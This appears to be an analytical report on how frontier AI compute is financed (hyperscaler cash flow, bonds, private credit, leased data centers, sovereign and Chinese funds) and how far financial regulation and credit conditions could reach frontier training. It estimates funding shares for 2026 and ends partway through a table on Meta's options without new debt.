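# Which AI developers financial regulation and credit conditions can reach

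## Where AI money comes from and what it means for financial rules to reach it

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the best current level of capability. Training these models and running them for customers takes data centers full of specialised chips. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes the current phase of the AI boom as an infrastructure buildout as much as a software story, and Columbia Business School puts the price of a single state-of-the-art AI campus at more than $8 billion. The money comes from the profits of large technology companies, bonds, loans from banks and investment funds, share sales, and state funds in the Gulf and China.

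Governments regulate some of this money closely. Banks must hold capital against the loans they make, companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts, and sanctions law forbids dealings with named parties. Other money funds data centers without being subject to any significant financial rule. How exposed a developer is to financial regulation, or to lenders becoming less willing to lend, therefore depends on who funds it.

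A financial lever is a rule, a supervisory act or a change in credit conditions that makes money more expensive, harder to get or subject to conditions. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules to protect depositors, policyholders and investors, without considering AI. How tightening these rules would affect AI development is a factual question, separate from whether anyone should tighten them.

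### The payers

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, sort the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centers and rent out computing, and AI laboratories that train models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world's cloud market. These three companies, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle are called hyperscalers. The three categories overlap considerably. Google and Meta, for example, also train their own frontier models, which they fund largely from advertising revenue.

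OpenAI and Anthropic are laboratories without a large older business behind them. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, they buy computing from cloud companies rather than owning large data centers, so other companies make most of the capital investment behind it. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's surplus (in the Gulf mostly from oil and gas), buy stakes in laboratories and data-center projects. China has its own payers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run clouds and train models, while DeepSeek and Z.AI are laboratories.

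Some of the money returns to the investors who provided it, an arrangement that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, called circular financing in a November 2026 speech. Hyperscalers and chip makers buy shares in smaller firms, which then use the money to rent or buy computing from the investor. Barr put these stakes at more than $100 billion in total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The sums are small for the investors but critical for the recipients. This complicates financial rules, because a laboratory that looks dependent on outside capital may be funded partly by a hyperscaler's own cash.

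### From an investor to a training run

The most direct source of AI money is a company's own earnings. Google, for example, sells advertising, covers its running costs and buys chips with what remains. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending. A company with plenty of it can self-fund, meaning it can pay for AI with money it already controls and without an outsider's approval. But free cash flow is shrinking. The hyperscalers made about $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) forecasts roughly double that for 2026, enough to put capital spending on course to exceed operating cash flow.

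A company that runs short of cash can sell equity or take on debt. Equity is a share of ownership. Its investors have no repayment date, share in the profits and bear losses first. Debt is a loan with interest and a repayment date. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain that AI companies lean towards debt because their share prices swing, investors will buy new stock only during short periods, and new shares dilute existing owners for projects that take years to pay back.

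World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* reports that Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is funded with $27 billion of loans from private credit funds and $3 billion of equity from Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. On those figures, a 10% fall in the project's value would wipe out the equity, and the lenders would bear any further losses.

Both sums went to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists to own one project and borrow against it, rather than directly to Meta. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement. The hyperscaler holds a minority stake in the vehicle and signs a long lease, the vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The hyperscaler may also provide a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the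 asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends.

Private credit is lending that investment funds and similar lenders negotiate directly with borrowers, without going through banks or the public bond market. The Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks*, a chapter of its spring 2026 stability report, puts the US total at about $1.4 trillion, or a tenth of the debt of American non-financial corporations. Institutions that invest in these funds have traditionally locked up their money for seven to ten years. Such a fund can keep lending through bad news because its investors cannot withdraw their money.

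Suppose a nurse in Ohio pays a dollar in premiums on a life-insurance policy, and the insurer places it with a private credit fund. As Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash*, much "private" credit is the general public's money, which fund managers collect from retirement accounts, life insurance and pensions. The rest of the dollar's route can follow a real transaction described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

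Funds managed by Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt to a vehicle called AI XPV Platform. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom, which gains from each TPU deployment, backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion more to build data centers for the racks. They lease the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic, and Google conditionally backs Fluidstack's rent.

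The nurse's dollar ends up paying for a small part of a server rack, in a building whose owner does not rent to Anthropic directly. Anthropic can use the rack to train its next model or to answer customers' requests, and its lease payments go back up the chain to repay the dollar with interest.

### The regulatory perimeter

Under prudential supervision, an authority monitors whether an institution, such as a bank or insurer, can survive losses. The regulatory perimeter separates institutions supervised this way from other lenders and investors. The dollar crosses this perimeter at least once on its way to Anthropic, and each American supervisor sees only part of its route.

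Bank supervisors have the strongest tools. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can require a bank to fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, stress-test it, and send examiners to question individual loans. A national bank generally may not lend a single borrower more than 15% of its capital. Supervisors can also issue warnings. Hill (2026) reported in *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* that on November 13, 2026 the OCC cautioned banks about lending to the AI buildout, and named opaque funding arrangements, fast-depreciating hardware and local opposition among the sources of credit risk. Such a warning does not prohibit any lending, but a bank that ignores it can expect harder questions at its next examination.

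US states supervise insurers. A state insurance department can demand more capital from an insurer that buys riskier assets, and many states cap how much an insurer may put into one issuer or one class of investment. These powers matter for AI because life insurers have been buying more risky and illiquid assets for a decade and have helped private credit grow, as the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* records. American life insurers had about $11 trillion in assets at the end of 2025.

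Regulators have weaker tools for pensions. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires managers of private employers' pension money to act prudently and diversify, and the Department of Labor can enforce this. The Act sets no capital requirement comparable to a bank's and has no general list of forbidden assets. Pension funds for state and city employees are governed by state law and their own boards.

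The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) works mainly through disclosure. It can require companies that sell securities to the public to reveal their debts, leases and risks, and it collects confidential reports from the advisers of large private funds. It also limits some funds that ordinary savers use. For example, a mutual fund may hold no more than 15% of its net assets in illiquid investments. But the SEC has no general power to decide how much a private credit fund for institutions lends to a data center or how much a listed company spends on one.

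Much AI funding falls outside these rules. AI XPV Platform has no prudential supervisor of its own, nor does Google when it spends its advertising income. A Gulf sovereign fund answers to its own state. The European Union has a similar system, with common capital rules for banks and insurers, but its revised directive on fund managers also caps borrowing by funds that make loans. US law sets no such cap for private funds.

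Supervisors have an indirect hold on lenders outside the regulatory perimeter because those lenders borrow from banks. By the Federal Reserve's figures, American banks had promised $2.6 trillion of credit to other financial firms at the end of 2025, about a quarter of it to private equity, private credit and business development companies (investment companies that lend to mid-sized firms). The largest US bank holding companies have a combined exposure of close to $1 trillion to big technology firms, data-center developers, AI-related vehicles, private credit and utilities, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data-center debt. A bank supervisor can make borrowing more expensive for some of these holders,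 but it cannot give them orders.

### A definition of reach

Reach is how far a lever changes a developer's spending. It depends on how much of the developer's money the lever touches, how hard the lever bites and how much of the lost money the developer can find elsewhere:

**proportional fall in spending = share of spending that uses the channel × fraction of the channel removed × fraction that cannot be replaced**

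A funding channel is a way money reaches AI computing, such as bonds, private loans or retained profits. The table applies the formula to two imaginary firms, and all its figures are assumptions.

| | Cash-rich firm | Heavy borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI | $90 billion | $20 billion |
| Borrowing through the channel | $30 billion (one third) | $17 billion (85%) |
| Loss when the lever removes half | $15 billion | $8.5 billion |
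| Money found elsewhere | $10 billion (two thirds of the loss) | $1.7 billion (one fifth of the loss) |
| Cut in spending | $5 billion (about 6%) | $6.8 billion (34%) |

The same measure cuts the heavy borrower's spending about six times as deeply as the other firm's. Its larger share of borrowing explains only a factor of about two and a half, and the rest comes from its poorer alternatives. Anyone who looked only at debt levels would therefore badly underestimate the difference between the two firms.

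The share has to include borrowing that other companies do on the developer's behalf. Anthropic rents its TPUs and a financing vehicle holds the debt, but if lenders refused to fund the next such vehicle, Anthropic would be short of chips. The fraction removed usually applies only to new money. Lenders who have committed to 16 stages of funding will normally have to pay them out, so a rule that arrives halfway through may not have an effect until the next deal, a year or more later.

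The last term is the hardest to know beforehand. A developer may replace lost loans with its own cash, new shares or loans from a lender the rule does not cover. The last of these is called leakage. How much borrowers replace has to be measured, and it changes with time. A firm that finds nothing in the first month may find most of the money within a year. It also depends on what other lenders do. If only banks pull back, private credit funds can lend instead, but if both pull back in the same month, the fraction that cannot be replaced rises for both. Estimating the effect of each lever as if it acted alone, then adding the effects, would therefore give too small a total.

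### Contact without reach

A financial rule can affect a company's money without reaching the company, in the sense of changing what it does. The standard case is a rich company that borrows by choice. By Chicago Booth's count, the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, against a yearly average of about $28 billion from 2020 to 2024, even though their operating cash flow still covered their capital spending that year. Such a company may borrow because interest is low or because it wants to keep its cash for other purposes. It may also want to keep debt off its balance sheet, which, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* explains, lets hyperscalers build without raising the leverage ratios on which their credit ratings depend.

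According to Columbia Business School's account of the boom, the biggest technology companies are turning to outside investors because they "can't — or don't want to" pay for everything themselves. How far financial rules reach a company depends on which reason applies. A company that cannot pay has to build less if it loses outside funding. One that prefers not to pay can use its own money when it must, which brings the fraction that cannot be replaced, and therefore the whole product, down to nearly zero, however many bonds the company has sold.

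Companies can also move from optional to necessary borrowing. The Federal Reserve said in its November 2026 report that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to issue debt, at least until this year, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If capital spending does overtake operating cash flow, some optional borrowing will become necessary. Measures affecting the bond market that would have done nothing in 2024 could then begin to matter, so any estimate of their reach should be dated.

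### Reaching the company and reaching the training run

A developer that cuts its spending may not reduce its frontier training, because it chooses what to cut and can start with share buybacks, hiring or unrelated projects. But training is not guaranteed to be spared. In Ramzanali's sketch of a burst AI bubble, hyperscalers halt data-center construction (especially at sites they do not own), dismiss workers and pause spending on cost centers, including research and development.

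A laboratory can also protect training by taking computing from customers, because the same chips can do both jobs. If a laboratory splits its computing equally between the two and loses 6% of the total, it can spare training by cutting the computing that serves customers by 12%, which might mean slower answers or tighter usage limits. If it loses 34%, sparing training would take 68% of the computing that serves customers, and with it much of the revenue that pays next year's rent. It is therefore much harder to shield frontier training from a large cut than from a small one. Outsiders can rarely check which use was cut because, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, conglomerates such as Google and Meta do not disclose the finances of their AI research units.

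### Raising the price and forbidding the deal

Some levers, such as bank capital requirements, make borrowing more expensive but let the borrower decide whether to go ahead. For example, a bank might fund $10 of every $100 it lends with shareholders' money, on which it must earn 12%, and borrow the rest at 5%. If a supervisor doubled the requirement for AI loans, the bank would have to replace another $10 of borrowed money with shareholders' money. That would cost it an extra 70 cents a year for every $100 lent, so it would have to charge the borrower about 0.7 percentage points more to cover the cost.

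Whether such a rise stops a company from borrowing depends on its margin. In the deal that Epoch AI describes, the largest slice of debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while a junior slice without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. Paying the junior rate on the large slice would have added about $660 million a year in interest. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the extra interest would have been less than 1.5% of revenue, and a company growing that fast would very probably have paid it. A chip-rental company that earns 8% a year on its chips (again an assumed figure) would make money borrowing at 5.75% but lose money at 8.5%, so it would stop ordering chips at the higher rate.

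Price levers can also work without a regulator. Barr observed that firms with weaker credit had seen their cost of capital rise significantly in the months before November 2026 (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). These firms had turned to more complicated loans against their assets instead.

A prohibition blocks a transaction no matter what the borrower offers to pay. Examples are sanctions, bans on investing in certain foreign companies and the 15% limit on a national bank's loans to one borrower. A full ban closes the whole funding channel within its scope, and Anthropic's revenue would not help against it. But if a ban covers only banks, a borrower can go to a private credit fund. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such funds lend to AI companies at an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate. If the fund's terms are more expensive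 than the bank's, the ban in effect raises the borrower's cost of funding, and its response again depends on its margin.

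## What share of frontier computing each source of money pays for

How much frontier computing a financial rule or a change in credit conditions can reach depends first on how much of the spending comes from the source of money it affects. A source's funding share is the money it supplies for frontier computing in a year, divided by all the money spent on frontier computing that year. Central banks, investment banks and rating agencies publish many totals for AI finance, but none of these totals gives a funding share directly.

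Some totals cover one year's spending, while others cover debts built up over many years or payments promised far into the future. Richter quotes Barr as expecting the seven largest AI companies to owe more than $800 billion on their balance sheets by the end of 2026, but part of that debt predates the AI boom. Barr also cites $3 trillion or more in leases, contracts and guarantees, which cover payments due over many years. Dividing either sum by one year's spending would not give a meaningful share.

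Adding totals can also count the same money twice. Suppose a venture fund invests $1 billion in a laboratory, the laboratory pays it to a cloud company as rent, and the cloud company uses it to buy chips. Equity and capital spending would then add up to $2 billion for $1 billion of chips. The same happens when the cloud company is itself the investor. Counting money only when somebody uses it to buy chips or build a data center avoids this.

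Most totals also cover every data center, whoever uses it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An estimate for 2026 therefore has to start with all AI computing and then narrow to frontier computing.

### Hyperscalers' cash and bonds

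The largest sums are also the best documented. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $750 billion for the year, against operating cash flow of roughly $778 billion (CNA, 2026). It expected them to issue debt equal to about a third of that spending, or about $250 billion, which matches its forecast for bond sales by the five hyperscalers, including Oracle.

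The forecast looks reasonable, or a little low. Four of the five had sold about $194 billion of bonds by July 7, compared with roughly $108 billion in all of 2025. By November the hyperscalers had issued more than $200 billion on the American market alone, according to European Central Bank figures reported in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

The share of the data centers that bonds pay for can't be determined, because cash from customers and cash from bondholders go into the same accounts. If all the borrowed money goes into capital spending, it covers a third of the $750 billion total. The companies' own cash pays the other $500 billion, which leaves them $278 billion for dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions and old debts. If their own cash goes into capital spending first, it covers the whole $750 billion, and the bonds in effect pay for dividends and buybacks.

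The first way of counting describes what the companies are doing, while the second is closer to what they could do if the bond market closed. On Goldman's figures, they could build everything they planned and still have $28 billion left. That would be a thin margin for five companies with shareholders to pay, and the total hides differences between them. The European Central Bank says that free cash flow turned negative this year at most hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the five companies' combined capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

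Another "third" in circulation refers to a funding shortfall. An equity analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects the four largest hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. They would have to raise the difference from outside or build less. Goldman's third for 2026 is borrowing by companies whose combined cash flow could still just about cover their spending.

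Goldman expects hyperscalers to issue $400 billion of bonds in 2027 and debt issuance to equal around 35% of their capital spending, which implies spending of more than $1.1 trillion. The share of spending financed by debt would barely change, but the companies would need to find buyers for 60% more bonds.

### Debt of other borrowers

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report counts debt more widely, covering borrowing by hyperscalers and others for what it calls advanced computing. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that new debt of this kind had reached $680 billion by October. It was $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (Habertürk, 2026). The same article cites the Fed's findings that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly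 traded computing debt was outstanding in October, and that computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued this year. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies judge relatively safe.

The 31% is AI's share of the bond market, not the share of AI computing that debt pays for, although it is close to Goldman's third. It would fall if railways and drug companies borrowed more, even if AI companies changed nothing. Eufinger and Sakasai, writing for the business school IESE, put AI at roughly 30% of *net* new investment-grade supply in dollars, which is also a share of the bond market, but after repayments. The $1.1 trillion can't be used to calculate a funding share either, because it includes debt from earlier years. It also leaves out private loans, which the Federal Reserve says make the full total hard to measure. Gomes (2026) had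 made a similar complaint in August in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*.

The $680 billion of new debt is more useful. It presumably includes the hyperscalers' bonds, so subtracting Goldman's full-year figure of $250 billion for those bonds leaves about $430 billion for neoclouds, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles and other companies in the supply chain.

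Only part of that $430 billion buys chips or buildings in 2026. Some of it replaces older loans, and some arrives in stages, like the 16 instalments of the Anthropic chip deal. Lending by euro-area banks provides a small sample of the delay. By June, they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, but the borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, or 45%, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. If between a quarter and three quarters of the $430 billion pays for building this year, that is $110 billion to $320 billion.

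A rough check against another Goldman figure suggests that other borrowers' debt is at the bottom of the range. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman model that implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026. The $750 billion for hyperscalers is almost as large, but it includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Assuming a fifth of it is unrelated, hyperscalers account for $600 billion of the $765 billion, which leaves $165 billion for all other builders, including those in China. However, the model dates from May or earlier, before much of this year's borrowing.

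### Equity, Gulf funds and China

Estimates for the remaining channels are much less certain. Wang and Chen, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Using this as the equity figure would be a serious mistake because it includes investment in companies that build applications and own no data centers, and it pays for salaries as well as computing. It would also count some money twice. Much of what laboratories spend on computing is rent paid to cloud companies, which the estimate already counts in the hyperscalers' operating cash.

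The estimate also needs to include equity that pays directly for construction, in data-center vehicles, neoclouds and laboratories that build for themselves. The Hyperion project had $1 of equity for every $9 of loans. Applying that ratio to other borrowers' debt gives about $10 billion using the lowest debt estimate and $36 billion using the highest. Stock-market listings could add to the high figure. The European Central Bank's staff expect American listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with about $44 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. If a third of the $212 billion went into computing within the year, the high figure would rise to roughly $100 billion. That share is a guess and probably too high, because many of the companies that list have nothing to do with AI and those that do will spend the proceeds over several years.

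Gulf sovereign funds supply some of this equity, so a separate entry for them would count their money twice. If we assume they provide a tenth of the low figure or a fifth of the high one, they contribute between $1 billion and $20 billion. This range excludes data centers that Gulf states build at home for their own use.

The estimate for China starts from Alibaba's February 2025 pledge to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. If all Chinese companies and public bodies together spend three to six times as much as Alibaba, China's total is about $50 billion to $100 billion a year. The multiple is again an assumption, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the money comes from company profits, bank loans or state funds.

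### The estimate for 2026

The table combines these figures and counts the hyperscalers' bonds under capital spending. Its shares are based on the midpoint of each range, for a total of about $1.1 trillion.

| Funding channel | Amount in 2026 | Share | Certainty | Who regulates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | $500 billion | 46% | Good for the total, poor for the split between cash and bonds | No prudential supervisor; the SEC requires disclosure |
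| Hyperscalers' bonds | $250 billion | 23% | Good; actual sales support the forecast | The SEC, through disclosure; supervisors of the insurers and banks that buy the bonds |
| Debt of other borrowers | $110–320 billion | 20% | Poor; timing unknown and private loans hard to count | Bank and insurance supervisors, through the lenders; the SEC for public bonds |
| Equity that pays for construction | $10–100 billion | 5% | Very poor | The SEC, mainly for public offerings |
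| Gulf funds (part of the equity above) | $1–20 billion | about 1% | Very poor; assumed fractions | Their own governments; American reviews of foreign investment |
| Chinese companies and state money | $50–100 billion | 7% | Very poor; scaled up from one company | Chinese authorities; American sanctions and investment bans at the edges |

On these figures, the hyperscalers' own cash is the largest source, and debt of all kinds pays for about 42%. But the result depends heavily on whether the bonds are assumed to fund capital spending. If the hyperscalers' cash goes into capital spending first and every other channel is at the bottom of its range, cash pays for about 80% of the total. If the bonds go into capital spending and every other channel is at the top of its range, cash pays for about 40%. Operating cash is therefore a major source under any reasonable assumption, but the estimate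 doesn't show whether building could continue at its current pace without debt.

The banks' share is even harder to isolate, because some of their money passes through private credit funds first. The largest American bank holding companies have nearly $1 trillion of exposure, but that figure, like the debt totals, is the amount outstanding on one date, so it is a poor guide to what banks pay for in a year.

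### From AI computing to the frontier

The table describes all AI computing, and frontier developers may have a different mix of funding sources. OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the world total, which is at least a fifth, and perhaps more than 30%, of the five leading laboratories' combined computing. OpenAI rents this capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as its main suppliers in 2026. A laboratory that rents from CoreWeave relies on much more borrowed money than Google does when it builds its own capacity.

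Suppose frontier computing depends twice as heavily on equity and on debt owed by borrowers other than hyperscalers as other AI computing does. The hyperscalers' cash would then fall from 46% to 37% of the total, and other borrowers' debt would rise from 20% to 32%. This is only a sensitivity test, but it shows that a channel can matter more at the frontier than in the data-center market as a whole.

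Equity pays for a small part of data center construction, but it has paid for most of the spending of OpenAI, a leading laboratory that rents data centers. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $34 billion and took in about $13 billion in revenue, according to the audited figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Customers covered 38% of its spending, and the rest had to come from investors or from money it had raised earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 computing budget. If customers covered the same share of that, outside money would have to cover $31 billion.

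### Training and serving customers

No lender funds training and serving customers separately, because both use the same chips, but company accounts give some idea of the split. Epoch AI, working from reports in The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, a 60–40 split. These figures are projections from December 2025, which Epoch expects to be close to the final ones.

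OpenAI's accounts point to almost the same ratio. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and that the direct cost of its sales was $7.5 billion. If the payments to Microsoft were for research computing and the cost of sales was all computing for customers, research took 59% of the computing spending. Both assumptions are approximate, because OpenAI also rents research computing elsewhere and the cost of sales probably includes some expenses other than chips. But the two items add up to $18 billion, close to the roughly $17 billion that Epoch's comparison with 2026 implies OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

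If all five leading laboratories use about 60% of their computing for research and training, and together they use less than half of the world's AI computing, then their research and training take less than 30% of the world's total. The final training run of a new model takes much less, since Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments.

Training relies on outside money more than serving customers does. OpenAI's 2025 revenue covered the $7.5 billion cost of its sales and left about $5.5 billion. Even if all of this had gone to research and development, it would have covered only 29% of that spending, and investors would have had to pay for the other 71%. If investors had stopped supplying equity in 2025, OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT running but would have had to cut research deeply.

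The balance has probably changed since then, at least at Anthropic. Epoch's 2025 figures imply that Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. At the same margin, that would leave almost $19 billion a year, more than four times its 2025 spending on training and research computing. Serving customers would cost about $28 billion, so research would have to reach $42 billion, about ten times its 2025 level, to keep its 60% share of computing spending. It seems more likely that serving customers now takes the larger part of Anthropic's computing. Both laboratories' 2025 accounts are therefore a weak guide to how much frontier training still depends on investors.

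### If leases count as debt

BIS points out that leasing makes a hyperscaler's capital spending and debt look smaller, because rent over many years replaces a large upfront payment. The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion in future data-center lease payments at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun.

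By the second quarter of 2026, leases that had not yet begun were approaching $1 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's count in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). That is roughly $340 billion more than half a year earlier, but the comparison is inexact because the Federal Reserve's list also includes Broadcom and Nvidia (UA.News, *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*) and some older leases will have begun in the meantime.

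Both counts add up future rent without discounting it, although a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar owed today. If the hyperscalers pay the $340 billion evenly over 15 years and the interest rate is 5.5% (both assumed), that rent is worth about $230 billion now. Treating those leases as purchases on credit adds $230 billion to both the hyperscalers' spending and their debt. Debt would then fund $480 billion of their $980 billion in spending, or almost half instead of a third.

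For AI computing as a whole the change is smaller, because the special-purpose vehicle that owns a leased building has already borrowed to build it. The table counts that loan under other borrowers, so adding the lease would count the same data center twice. Instead, the loan should move to the hyperscaler's row. If half of the other borrowers' debt belongs to vehicles with a hyperscaler as tenant, hyperscaler debt rises from 23% to 33% of funding, and other borrowers' debt falls from 20% to 10%. Debt's total share stays at 42%, but much more of it then depends on companies with large cash flows, which could pay for some of the buildings themselves if lenders refused to fund the vehicles.

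## Technology giants: operating cash, bonds and leased data centers

The largest technology companies are less able than they were a few years ago to pay for everything themselves. Their ability to do so is the usual reason for thinking that financial rules cannot touch them. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $97 billion of capital investments in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the 2026 total to exceed $800 billion, more than their combined operating cash flow. In June, Bank of America made a slightly lower forecast, cited in GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026), that the five companies would spend about 90% of their operating cash on capital investment this year, up from 65% in 2025.

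### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash between July and September, and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Free cash flow had also been negative the quarter before, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The $9.1 billion shortfall overstates the pressure from AI, because it includes $5.2 billion that Alphabet paid for an old European Commission fine. Without the fine, the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion.

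Meta came closer to covering its capital spending with operating cash. Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.8 billion and capital spending of $34.9 billion, which left free cash flow at minus $2.1 billion.

The two Amazon figures that appear most often in the news cover different periods. Capital spending was $77.3 billion in the third quarter alone, while $42.4 billion is the amount by which spending exceeded operating cash flow over the twelve months to September. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for those twelve months, so its net capital spending must have been about $211 billion. The twelve-month shortfall had been only $7.6 billion one quarter earlier, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), so free cash flow in the third quarter was about $35 billion worse than in the same quarter of 2025.

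| | Period | Operating cash | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Share of spending that operating cash covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 82% |
| Meta | Third quarter | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 94% |
| Amazon | Twelve months to September | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | 80% |

Microsoft still funds its spending from its own cash flow. Its free cash flow was positive and beat analysts' estimates, and it lowered its spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion. Oracle, at the other extreme, told investors that it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity this year, the same amount that GlobalCapital expected it to invest.

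Microsoft covers its capital spending with cash from its operations. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta cover about four-fifths or more of theirs, and Oracle falls short. The share covered will probably fall in 2027, since Alphabet and Amazon have both announced large increases in capital spending. One investor told CNA that the market could be scared if Alphabet's figure were $300 billion. At the third-quarter rate, excluding the fine, Alphabet's operations would generate $190 billion in cash a year, less than two-thirds of that sum.

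### Bonds in six currencies

The hyperscalers have covered the difference mainly with bonds. Meta issued its first bond in August 2022 and now owes bondholders about $109 billion, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026). Some of this borrowing still looks optional. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, more than four times its shortfall, and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion of cash and securities.

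Investor demand for hyperscaler bonds had weakened by July. CNA reports that, by Apollo's calculation, the bonds' cover ratio (orders divided by the amount on sale) fell from nearly five in February to below two in July. Orders for Amazon's dollar bonds were 3.4 times the amount on sale in March and about 1.6 times in July.

Then in November Meta sold €9 billion of bonds, its first in euros, and investors ordered €53 billion, 5.9 times the amount on offer. The high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that demand had recovered, because ratios depend on the size of the sale, and investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order often ask for more than they want. If Amazon's July offering was the $25 billion sale that CNA describes, it drew about $40 billion of orders, not far below what Meta drew for a much smaller sale. Meta had also found buyers who had never been able to buy its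 debt in their own currency.

Other hyperscalers have done the same. By June they had raised $107 billion from bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $62 billion, more than a third of the total, in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, according to CreditSights figures in GlobalCapital. The currency is only a rough guide to who holds the bonds, since an American fund can buy euro bonds and a Japanese insurer can buy dollar bonds. If an American rule made these bonds less attractive to American insurers, a hyperscaler could still try several other markets, and no single supervisor covers them all.

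Existing rules could also limit how much these companies borrow. Many insurers and bond funds are allowed to put only a certain share of their money into one company. A fund with a 3% cap that already holds 2.9% of its assets in Amazon bonds can buy almost no more, whatever interest Amazon offers. Because there are only five hyperscalers, such caps could start to restrict their borrowing even if no regulator changes them. Goldman Sachs expects market saturation and the concentration of so much debt in a few companies to become tighter constraints as bond sales grow.

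### What Meta could do without new debt

If Meta could not borrow in 2027 and invested $200 billion that year, cash from its operations would fall about $74 billion short of its investment and dividends. Its operations would bring in about $131 billion at the third-quarter rate, and it would pay $5.4 billion in dividends. The $200 billion is an assumption, since Meta expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 but has given no figure for 2027.

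| Option | What it would provide | Share of the $74 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop share buybacks | Nothing, because Meta reported none in the third quarter | 0% |
| Stop dividends | $5.4 billion a year | 7% |
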